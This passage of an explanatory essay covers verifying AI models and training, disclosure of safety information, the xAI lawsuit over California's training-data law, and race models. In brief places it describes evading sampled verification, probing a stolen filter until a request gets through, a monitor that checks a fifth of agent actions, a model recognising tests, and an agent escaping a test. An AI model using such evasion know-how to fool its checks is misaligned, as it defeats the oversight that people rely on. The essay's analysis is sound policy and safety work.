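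All three systems prove a whole-number version of the model, whereas companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds as it goes. Because of this rounding, even the order in which a chip adds numbers can slightly change the result, and one different word can change everything after it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced the ordinary way matched FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. An honest company could therefore fail the strict check unless it served customers the whole-number version, which might be a worse model. Solberg's version chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, although on two newer models its scores on standard tests fell by less than two percentage points.

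The proofs can also leak secrets. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that proofs of this kind would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses. A service that proved a million requests a day would reach that number in about half an hour, so Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that if a proof fails only for certain hidden calculations, an observer can learn a little about those calculations from each failure.

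FlashProve could still help outside evaluators, who can't tell whether the model they tested is the one customers use. If a company committed to its weights before the evaluation, customers could later check their replies against the same commitment. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services, and the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain.

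### Proving how a model was trained

Proving an entire training run in this way is still impractical. Training repeats a cycle of running the model, calculating changes to its weights, and applying them, and a full proof has to cover every cycle. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes to prove one cycle for VGG-11, a small image-recognition model. At that speed, proving 100,000 cycles would take almost three years. Liang and colleagues therefore prove a result of training, such as a test score, instead of the training itself. Their proof can't show what data the developer used or whether training stayed within a limit on computing power.

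Checking random parts of the run is more practical. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to each copy, along with the data and settings it used in between. The verifier then picks some segments at random, loads the weights from the start of each one, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved copy.

If the developer has falsified 1% of the segments, the chance of finding at least one false segment in 300 random checks is:

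1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Checking 300 segments in a run of 10,000 means repeating only 3% of the training. The method is much weaker against a small falsehood. If the developer falsified just one segment, perhaps to hide a short period of training on forbidden data, 300 checks would have only a 3% chance of finding it.

The 95% figure also assumes that the verifier recognises every false segment it checks. Different chips can give slightly different results, so the verifier has to allow some difference between results, and a careful cheat might stay within that margin. If the verifier missed half of the false segments it checked, its chance of finding at least one would fall to 78%.

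The developer must also commit to its records before it learns which segments the verifier will choose, and it must get only one attempt. If it could rearrange its records and draw a new sample each time, a developer with a 5% chance of escaping detection on each attempt would need about 20 attempts on average to succeed. This matters when the sample is derived from the commitment itself, because the developer can try different commitments in private.

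Song deals with this problem in a scheme for checking ordinary floating-point replies. The developer has to prove 105 random pieces from each of three groups of calculations. If half of a group is wrong, the chance of passing its 105 checks is 2^−105, so even a developer that made 2^64 attempts would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. But the scheme gives no guarantee if just under half of the calculations are wrong. To guard against cheating on as little as 10% of the calculations, the developer would have to prove 2,073 pieces instead of 315, which is roughly 6.6 times as much work. Song is an independent researcher whose main timed proof used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the scheme would work for frontier models.

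Sampling can take very little computing time if complete secrecy isn't needed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full zero-knowledge proof for a 7-billion-parameter model, which took 388 seconds, with a sampled method that took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the calculation. Each sampled proof includes the weights it checks, so it reveals a small part of the model.

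### Hardware that signs a statement

A secure chip can give evidence about what it ran without a long mathematical proof. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip. When the chip starts a protected program, it computes a digest of the software and signs a statement containing that digest and a fresh random number from the verifier. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key, compares the digest with that of the approved software, and uses the random number to confirm that the statement is new. If the software also computes a digest of the weights it loads, the statement can identify the model.

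A chip that reports which program it is running could let an auditor run a secret test on a secret model. The developer and the auditor would agree on a program, check the chip's statement that it is running that program, and then send in the encrypted weights and questions. The program would release only the score. The auditor could reuse the questions, which zkLLMPoT doesn't allow.

The verifier still has to trust the chip. According to Song, this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, its basic software and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. The method also works only on chips with the right features, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer under inspection may have the chips in its own building, with plenty of time to tamper with them. A signed statement shows which program the chip loaded,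 but that program may still have faults.

### Data that outsiders can query but not read

Anthropic has tried a less technical way of letting outsiders study confidential material. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes its pilot with METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford. Each of the three teams designed its own study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, but none could read any of the conversations.

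A researcher wrote a question such as "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Claude answered it for every conversation, and Anthropic's software grouped the answers into categories. The researcher saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated tasks that had real consequences for others or would be hard to undo. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones.

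Anthropic could review the researchers' work only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and details that might help people misuse its models. The researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. This affected less than 5% of the conversations in each study (fewer than about 12,500). Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data that Anthropic shared.

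The privacy protections also made mistakes harder to find. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the originals to check. The teams tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but its conversations are more casual than typical ones with Claude. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on the Claude data.

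The researchers also had to trust Anthropic to run the software correctly on the conversations it had described. In principle, the company could commit to the set of conversations and prove each of Claude's answers. If the average conversation were 1,000 tokens long and Claude's answers took as long to prove as Maverick's, one H100 chip would need about 26 days to prove one answer for each of 250,000 conversations. Coding sessions can be far longer than 1,000 tokens. For questions about how people use AI, trust and an occasional outside audit may be enough, but a state is unlikely to trust a rival's software in the same way.

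### Checking an agreement between states

An AI agreement between states could combine these methods with physical inspection. Each state would declare its large data centres, and the other would compare the list with satellite images and intelligence. Inspectors would count the chips, and sensors would measure how heavily the chips were used, so that the declared jobs had to account for all the computing. Developers would commit to the weights, code and data for each large job. A computer in the host's building would then repeat randomly chosen parts of the work and report only whether the results matched.

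*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than 20 mechanisms for checking compliance with rules on models, data and code, with the aim of protecting company secrets, state secrets and the privacy of people whose data the models use. The paper lists estimating computing work from physical sensors on AI chips as one of the problems that still need research.

Both sides also need to trust the computer that repeats the work. The inspectors may fear that a machine built by the host will always report a match, and the host may fear that one built by the inspectors contains a hidden transmitter. Both sides would need to examine the design and the finished machines, perhaps by choosing one at random to use and taking the others apart.

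Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal technical solutions aren't feasible yet. They argue that more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them. That makes an agreement possible sooner, but it brings back the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because states would rely most on human inspectors where they had the least technology to protect their secrets.

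*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a new body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would begin with information-sharing and later try out inspections. It would inspect only the largest clusters of chips and take care to protect trade secrets. The paper notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and intelligence instead. Concerns about Chinese espionage are likely to be a major obstacle to including China, according to the paper.

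States' willingness to accept inspection can change. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty within a country, such as a change of leader, can lead rivals to make agreements they had avoided. Rivals that expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks.

Companies can already use digests and secure chips, and states have long experience of satellite monitoring and weapons inspections. Zero-knowledge proofs work for individual replies from large models, but only in prototypes. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. It also describes early work on proving how much computing a training run used. Proving a frontier model's complete training run is not yet feasible.

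### Bad tests and undeclared computers

A developer could prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular model refused all 3,000 harmful requests in a test. The proof would rule out a false report or a last-minute change of model, but it would be just as valid if the requests were unrealistic or the model had recognised the test. If an auditor chooses the requests after the developer has committed to the weights, the developer cannot pick easy ones, but the auditor's requests may still fail to reveal dangerous behaviour.

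The methods also apply only to the models and computers that inspectors know about. If a company trains a second model in an undeclared data centre, every proof about the first can still be correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that some checks would miss large deployments that aren't open to the public, including those used for disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks and unsafe research. A copy of a model that has passed every check could also be running elsewhere without the safeguards that inspectors approved.

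## Which information should go to whom?

Cryptographic proofs can so far confirm only a few narrow facts about a hidden model. Someone still has to decide who may see most of what a developer knows, such as how a safeguard works or why an agent escaped from a test. Developers defend secrecy mainly on the grounds that attackers could misuse the information and rivals could profit from it. These risks need separate treatment because a training trick may be very valuable to a competitor but useless to a terrorist.

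### When publication helps attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research helps people misuse a technology more than it helps others stop them. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that holding it back was futile.

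Disclosure helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one popular version of this argument, that another team will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Whether to publish a finding also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a finding. Five could discover it on their own, 15 could apply it once they had read about it, and 80 lack the skill. A paper would help 15 groups. If the researchers also posted working code that 50 of the other 80 could run, they would help 65. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Publication would help the groups in this range even if hostile states can do the research themselves, as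 opponents of secrecy often point out. Those states may be among the five that don't need the paper.

Publication helps defenders if it tells them something new, if it leads more people to look for a remedy, and if a remedy exists that can reach everyone who needs it at a bearable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Attackers may well find the same flaw themselves, so keeping it secret protects people less than it seems to.

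A paper on how to make a dangerous virus is different, because knowing how to make the virus doesn't give anyone a vaccine. Researchers still have no vaccine for HIV, for example. Even when a vaccine exists, vaccinating a whole population takes far longer than updating its phones.

Some physical systems are also hard to patch. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. He had followed his own field's custom of publishing vulnerabilities, but locks are slow and expensive to fix.

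Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were thinking of misuse that exploits social habits. Criminals had already imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Frontier models now also find software flaws, which makes part of AI more like software security, the field Shevlane and Dafoe contrasted it with. Each flaw may have a patch, but a model that finds thousands at once could overwhelm the people who write patches.

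The test covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of openness, including holding developers to account, which is a large part of the case for disclosure laws. A disclosure that slightly helps attackers may therefore still be worth making.

### Three disclosures and four audiences

A developer's information can go to the public immediately or after a delay, to a regulator, or only to an auditor. A larger audience includes more people who could act on the information, but also more who could leak or misuse it.

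Suppose a test shows that a model gives novices substantial "uplift" in making a biological weapon, meaning that they get much further with the model than without it. An attacker could learn from this result alone that the model is worth trying, but he could find that out himself once it was on sale. The result also gives legislators and customers a reason to demand better safeguards, so it should be public by the time of release. If the model is unreleased and its weights are poorly protected, the announcement could wait until security improves.

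The details of the test, including the prompts that worked, should go only to the regulator. A list of the steps at which novices failed without the model would show an attacker which steps to ask the model about. Few defenders need that list, apart from government scientists and perhaps the companies that make DNA to order, which could screen for suspicious purchases. The regulator can pass each of them the relevant part. An auditor can check that the verdict matches the evidence, but it can't issue a warning on the state's behalf or change a rule.

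Details of a safeguard should go only to an auditor, because attackers can easily use knowledge of a defense to improve their attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a model that researchers at the University of Washington built to write fake news. When the researchers removed the articles their detection system caught, the rest were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of a developer's filter could similarly test requests against it in private until one got through.

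Computer security specialists distrust "security through obscurity" and prefer systems that stay safe even when attackers know the design. That works well for encryption, where the secret is a key that the owner can change. An AI filter has no such key, its weak points depend on what it learned in training, and the developer may not know all of them. The public can still learn what the filter should block and roughly how often it failed under the auditor's attacks. The developer can also publish a weakness after fixing it and warning other developers whose filters may share it.

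This arrangement relies on the auditor to keep secrets. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. METR also warns its staff against confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, since a listener could work out by elimination which ones they can access.

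Incidents are closer to software flaws, so a summary should become public after a delay. Whoever caused the incident already knows how it happened, but other developers can use the summary to check whether they have the same weakness. The developer should tell any organisation at risk immediately and the regulator within the legal deadline. The public summary can wait until the developer has fixed the weakness, but it needs a final date so that the developer can't keep postponing it by finding more to fix. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who rebuilt GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay for software flaws is often about a month, which seems a sensible starting point. California's annual, anonymised summaries will probably come too late and contain too little detail to help another developer prevent a similar incident.

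| | Public at once | Public after a delay | Regulator only | Auditor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test showing weapons uplift | Whether the model crossed the threshold | The same verdict, if the weights aren't yet secure | Tasks, size of the uplift, prompts and transcripts | – |
| Safeguard | What it should block and roughly how often it fails | Weaknesses the developer has fixed | – | Design, settings and attacks that still work |
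| Incident | A warning, if outsiders must protect themselves | Cause, timeline and remedy | Open flaws and confidential details about victims | – |

### Commercial secrets

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue someone who steals the information or breaks a promise to keep it confidential, but not a rival who works it out independently. Publishing the information ends the protection, but a developer can show its training method to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and still have a trade secret. Commercial secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep some things from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator or an auditor.

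Evidence of risk often overlaps with valuable methods because both concern how the developer made the model. Someone who wants to know whether a model might deceive its users will ask what behaviour the developer rewarded in training, and a rival would ask the same question to copy the method. Anthropic used this argument to defend its redactions of METR's evidence on what had sped up Anthropic's research.

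A company can cite security or commercial secrecy to hide an embarrassment. Suppose its monitor checks only a fifth of what its internal agents do. The company could say that publishing this figure would tell attackers how likely they are to go unnoticed, or that it would reveal how the company uses its computing power. Both claims might be true, but withholding the figure would also spare the company bad publicity. Laws that require a reason for each redaction don't solve this, because the public can't check the reason against the redacted text.

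### How an outsider can vouch for a redaction

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows how someone else can make that comparison. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would contribute to a catastrophe through its own actions. The company removed five passages from the public version but gave METR the full text in February and March 2026.

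METR judged the redactions by their general nature and scope, whether it agreed with the public reason for each, and whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency. It also considered whether any redacted passage was material to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property. METR accepted the labels overall, but said that one of these passages contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. That distinction would matter in a document required by California's frontier AI law, which lets a company remove trade secrets but doesn't list commercial sensitivity as a separate ground. The fifth label was "public safety", which METR thought should have been "public safety and operational security".

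METR concluded that publishing any of the five withheld passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside. The withheld material had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions.

A reader who trusts METR can therefore be fairly confident that the blacked-out passages don't hide a reason to reject the report. This assurance is much better than the company's word, and it reveals almost nothing about the passages. But METR was checking redactions, so its review would not have covered an embarrassing fact that Anthropic left out of the draft. Anthropic also gave METR information in private correspondence, and METR did not assess whether each piece of it belonged in the report.

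METR's own review also had to pass through Anthropic, which could have vetoed its publication. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if none had appeared. METR reworded one minor point about risk because it revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from the previous model in scale and training. The point concerned whether the previous model's good behaviour was evidence about the new one. METR disclosed the change and said it didn't affect any major conclusion.

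### xAI's case against California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and a lawsuit against it is testing how far a state can override commercial secrecy. Since January 2026, the law has applied to generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones, from developers of any size. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Unlike California's frontier AI law, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets.

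xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that its choice of data gives it an advantage only while rivals don't know it, so forced publication amounts to taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment prohibits. It also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and that the wording is too vague to follow.

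Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. To win on the property claim, xAI had to show that the law would make it reveal actual trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge found the claim too abstract, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company can't easily prove in public that a fact is a valuable secret, but courts can receive such evidence under seal.

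The free speech claim depends largely on how strictly the court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would need to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Courts are even more lenient with some requirements to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about a product.

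The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts the ruling, in which Bernal chose intermediate scrutiny. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. A customer might want to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data. He thought xAI was unlikely to win on free speech, but saw a "distinct possibility" that it eventually would, since evidence might show that such general summaries are of little use to consumers. On vagueness, he noted that a detailed list follows the phrase "high-level summary", and that xAI itself had no trouble using the supposedly unclear word "dataset".

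xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge did press California on where its power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The court had published no decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions could remain open even after it rules.

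Developers still have to publish the summaries, but those published so far are very general. Popular AI reports that OpenAI lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary lists similarly broad groups. Such a list seems to give competitors little to copy, though xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources.

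The drug-price decision, *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, is an important precedent. Oregon required manufacturers to report information about certain prescription drugs to the state, which could publish trade secrets if it judged that doing so was in the public interest. Judge Lucy Koh (2025) wrote the opinion reversing a lower court's judgment for the drug makers. The industry's lobby group, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. According to PhRMA's critical account, the decision applies intermediate scrutiny to all government reporting requirements about specific products and allows a state to act simply because companies know more than everyone else.

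xAI can point to a difference in how the secrets reach the public. The property law blog Inverse Condemnation notes that Oregon had not actually disclosed any trade secrets. AB 2013, by contrast, makes a developer post the information on its own website, with no official deciding case by case whether the public needs it.

### What the case means for other disclosure laws

If xAI won on its property or vagueness claims, the damage to other laws might be limited. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* argues that the free speech claim is more dangerous, because a broad ruling under strict scrutiny could threaten the frontier AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Those laws already let companies redact trade secrets, which answers much of xAI's property claim, but a company can still object that having to publish a document forces it to speak. Chris MacKenzie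 of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports California, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning is "probably pretty low".

A victory for California wouldn't fully protect the frontier laws either. AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts, such as when they collected their data. A frontier AI framework explains how a company judges catastrophic risk, which involves far more opinion. In January, Ninth Circuit judges hearing a challenge to California's climate disclosure laws asked where to draw the line between standardised data and narrative that depends on judgement (FBT Gibbons, *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*, 2026).

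Bernal's reasoning about consumers also fits system cards, which help people choose a product, better than it fits reports on models that a developer uses only internally, which nobody can buy. To defend a duty to report on an internal model, a state would probably have to rely on public safety. Public safety may well be a more important interest than informing consumers, but the report would be harder to describe as commercial speech.

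## Does knowing rivals' progress make a race safer?

Competitors also read disclosures. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup gave other developers some information about Anthropic's position in the race, but the redactions kept them from learning much about how to match the speedup.

News of a developer's progress changes what its rivals believe about the race, and they may respond by giving up, speeding up or taking more risks. Details of how the developer made that progress affect what rivals are able to do, regardless of their beliefs. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied the effects of news about progress, using mathematical models of races in which caution slows competitors down.

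### A race between two teams

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be. The model has five quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ.
- µ is the highest possible capability. When it is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.
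- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is the enmity between teams, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. Otherwise it causes a disaster, and every team gets 0.

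Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − D. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − D, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to overtake if:

(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which gives s ≤ D/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it sets its safety level to D/e or 1, whichever is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

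With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The laggard would have to reduce its own safety to 0.2 to catch up. Winning would then be worth 0.2, the same as losing (0.5 × 0.4), so the laggard doesn't overtake. The leader accepts the 60% risk of disaster to prevent the laggard from overtaking.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, including their own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows everyone's. They argued in 2013 that AI research was close to the first case, because groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The table applies their formulas to three examples.

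| Race | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A race is safest when teams don't know their own capabilities, because they can't tell whether they need to cut corners. Once they know, the weak teams realise that they will probably lose unless they take risks. In a two-team race, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the level of enmity between the teams.

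When teams also know each other's capabilities, a strong team may take risks too. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the stronger team has a capability of 1.2. If it doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If it learns that its rival has a capability of 1.0, it lowers its safety level to 0.4 and the risk triples to 60%. But if it learns that its rival has a capability of only 0.3, it chooses complete safety and the risk disappears.

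Public information therefore makes close races more dangerous and unequal ones safer, so its overall effect depends on how often each kind occurs. With private information, a two-team race is risky only if both teams are weak, and the probability of that falls roughly in proportion to 1/µ² as µ grows. With public information, the race is risky whenever the teams are close, and the probability of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ. Public information is therefore more dangerous when µ is large, meaning that ability matters a great deal.

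The claim in the abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* that danger rises the more the teams know about each other is too strong. The second row of the table is a counterexample, and the paper notes that public information can be safer when µ and enmity are low. With five teams, which is closer to the number of leading AI developers, the danger in the example is almost the same whether information is private or public. Merging two of the teams would probably reduce the danger more than changing what they know about each other.

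### How much a small lead is worth

In this model, a team with a slightly higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this certainty with a probability. Their competitors are two states developing a dangerous military technology, and the chance that one of them wins is:

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here "lead" is the difference between the two states' scores, which is negative for the state behind, and exp is the exponential function. The number m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 55% chance of winning at m = 2, where luck matters almost as much as effort, and an 88% chance at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, and the leader's safety is again min(1, D/e).

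In this model, public knowledge that two states are equally capable can be harmless or very dangerous, depending on m. Each state chooses a safety level of min(1, 2/(em)), where e is enmity. With enmity of 0.5 and m = 2, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners would hardly improve their chances of winning. With the same enmity and m = 20, both reduce their safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster.

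The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how decisive the race is. In a very decisive race, publicity is harmful mostly because close rivals learn that they are close. In a less decisive race, they have little reason to act on that news, while a state that is far behind learns that taking risks won't help it win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

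Even above that point, public information isn't necessarily much worse than private information. If the higher score always wins, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give about a 49% chance of disaster in both cases for the same enmity and µ. Emery-Xu and colleagues also agree that states that know nothing about their own capabilities are at least as safe as those that know only their own.

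It is hard to say how decisive the race in frontier AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology iterates on an existing one. Each frontier model is partly an iteration of the last, which suggests high decisiveness. Yet a company that comes second still sells its model, so a small lead may be worth less than in a race with a single prize. Beliefs also matter, because a developer that thinks its rivals expect a decisive breakthrough may cut corners even if it doubts that one is coming.

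Both models also assume at first that only the winner can cause a disaster. But frontier developers all run powerful AI systems, so a careless loser can cause one too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome, the danger rose regardless of what the states knew, partly because each state kept less of the benefit of its own caution.

A wide gap between rivals doesn't always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe, finds that a laggard that isn't very capable holds off on using it unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report from related work that a larger gap lowers the risk only when enmity is low, and raises it when enmity is high. A state that expects a hated rival to dominate it may see little point in waiting for a safe version.

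### Missiles, satellites and bombs

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with several historical races, including the Cold War missile race. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviet Union wanted the United States to think it had fallen far behind and give in to Soviet demands. The US Air Force did believe the Soviet lead was large, and estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. But the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

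According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the boast failed because the Soviet Union offered no proof of it. The Americans therefore behaved like the weak competitor in the private-information model, who takes risks because it might still win. An honest and credible account of Soviet missiles might have prevented the build-up. This explanation is plausible but imperfect, since the Air Force already thought the gap was large. The United States also kept building after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

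A mistaken fear of a rival also encouraged the atomic bomb programme. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet according to Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany's defeat was in sight. In both cases the programme outlasted the fear, so accurate information probably does more good before a government has committed its money and prestige.

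Accurate news of a rival's progress can also start a race. In the mid-1950s, the United States underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower made speed a low priority. He changed his mind after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons programme secret and assembled six weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own.

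These cases show that each effect is possible, but they can't show which is more common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate different parts of the model. The missile case also doesn't fit the model perfectly, because the main danger was a nuclear war between the two sides, whereas in the model the technology itself causes the disaster.

The missile gap is a warning for AI about unverified claims as much as about secrecy. A developer that exaggerates its progress to impress investors could make its rivals cut corners to match progress it hasn't made.

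### Sharing methods

Publishing methods affects the race more directly, because it reduces the leader's advantage. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examined this when the leading companies still published much of their research. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the frontier.

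A developer with a small lead has little room for caution. In Bostrom's example, a developer needs six more months to make a working AI controllable. If it is nine months ahead, it can pause and still finish first. If openness has cut its lead to three months, pausing would let a rival who may be less careful overtake it. The same problem arises if a safety measure makes the AI slower, because only a developer with a comfortable lead can use it and stay ahead.

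In the two-team model with public capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the ratio of its lead to the enmity between the teams. If enmity stays the same, halving a lead of 0.2 reduces safety from 0.4 to 0.2. But publishing methods may also reduce enmity. Bostrom points out that developers who expect to share the benefits of AI, even if they lose, have less reason to put speed before safety. If publishing halves both the lead and the enmity, safety stays at 0.4. In the model, publishing makes the race more dangerous only if it reduces the lead by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity.

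A developer might try to combine the advantages of openness and secrecy by publishing early research, which would spread anyway, and becoming secretive when the danger is greater. Bostrom objects that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its rivals have no reason to trust that it will share the benefits at the end.

Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, a theoretical paper on preventing dangerous races, describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since states that give up nuclear weapons can get help with peaceful nuclear technology. A leading AI developer could offer a rival access to useful models or research in exchange for a promise not to train something more dangerous.

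Bostrom is most positive about openness about safety techniques, which he says "seems unambiguously good" if it doesn't reveal too much else. A developer that learns an easier way to control its model can become safer without slowing down. Outsiders may also contribute more to safety than to performance, because a company can easily fool itself about how safe its AI is, while poor performance soon becomes obvious.

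The condition is hard to meet where safety evidence overlaps with valuable training methods, but some safety work is easier to separate from them. A company can warn others about a failure it has seen, or share a test for deceptive behaviour, without explaining how it made its model more capable.

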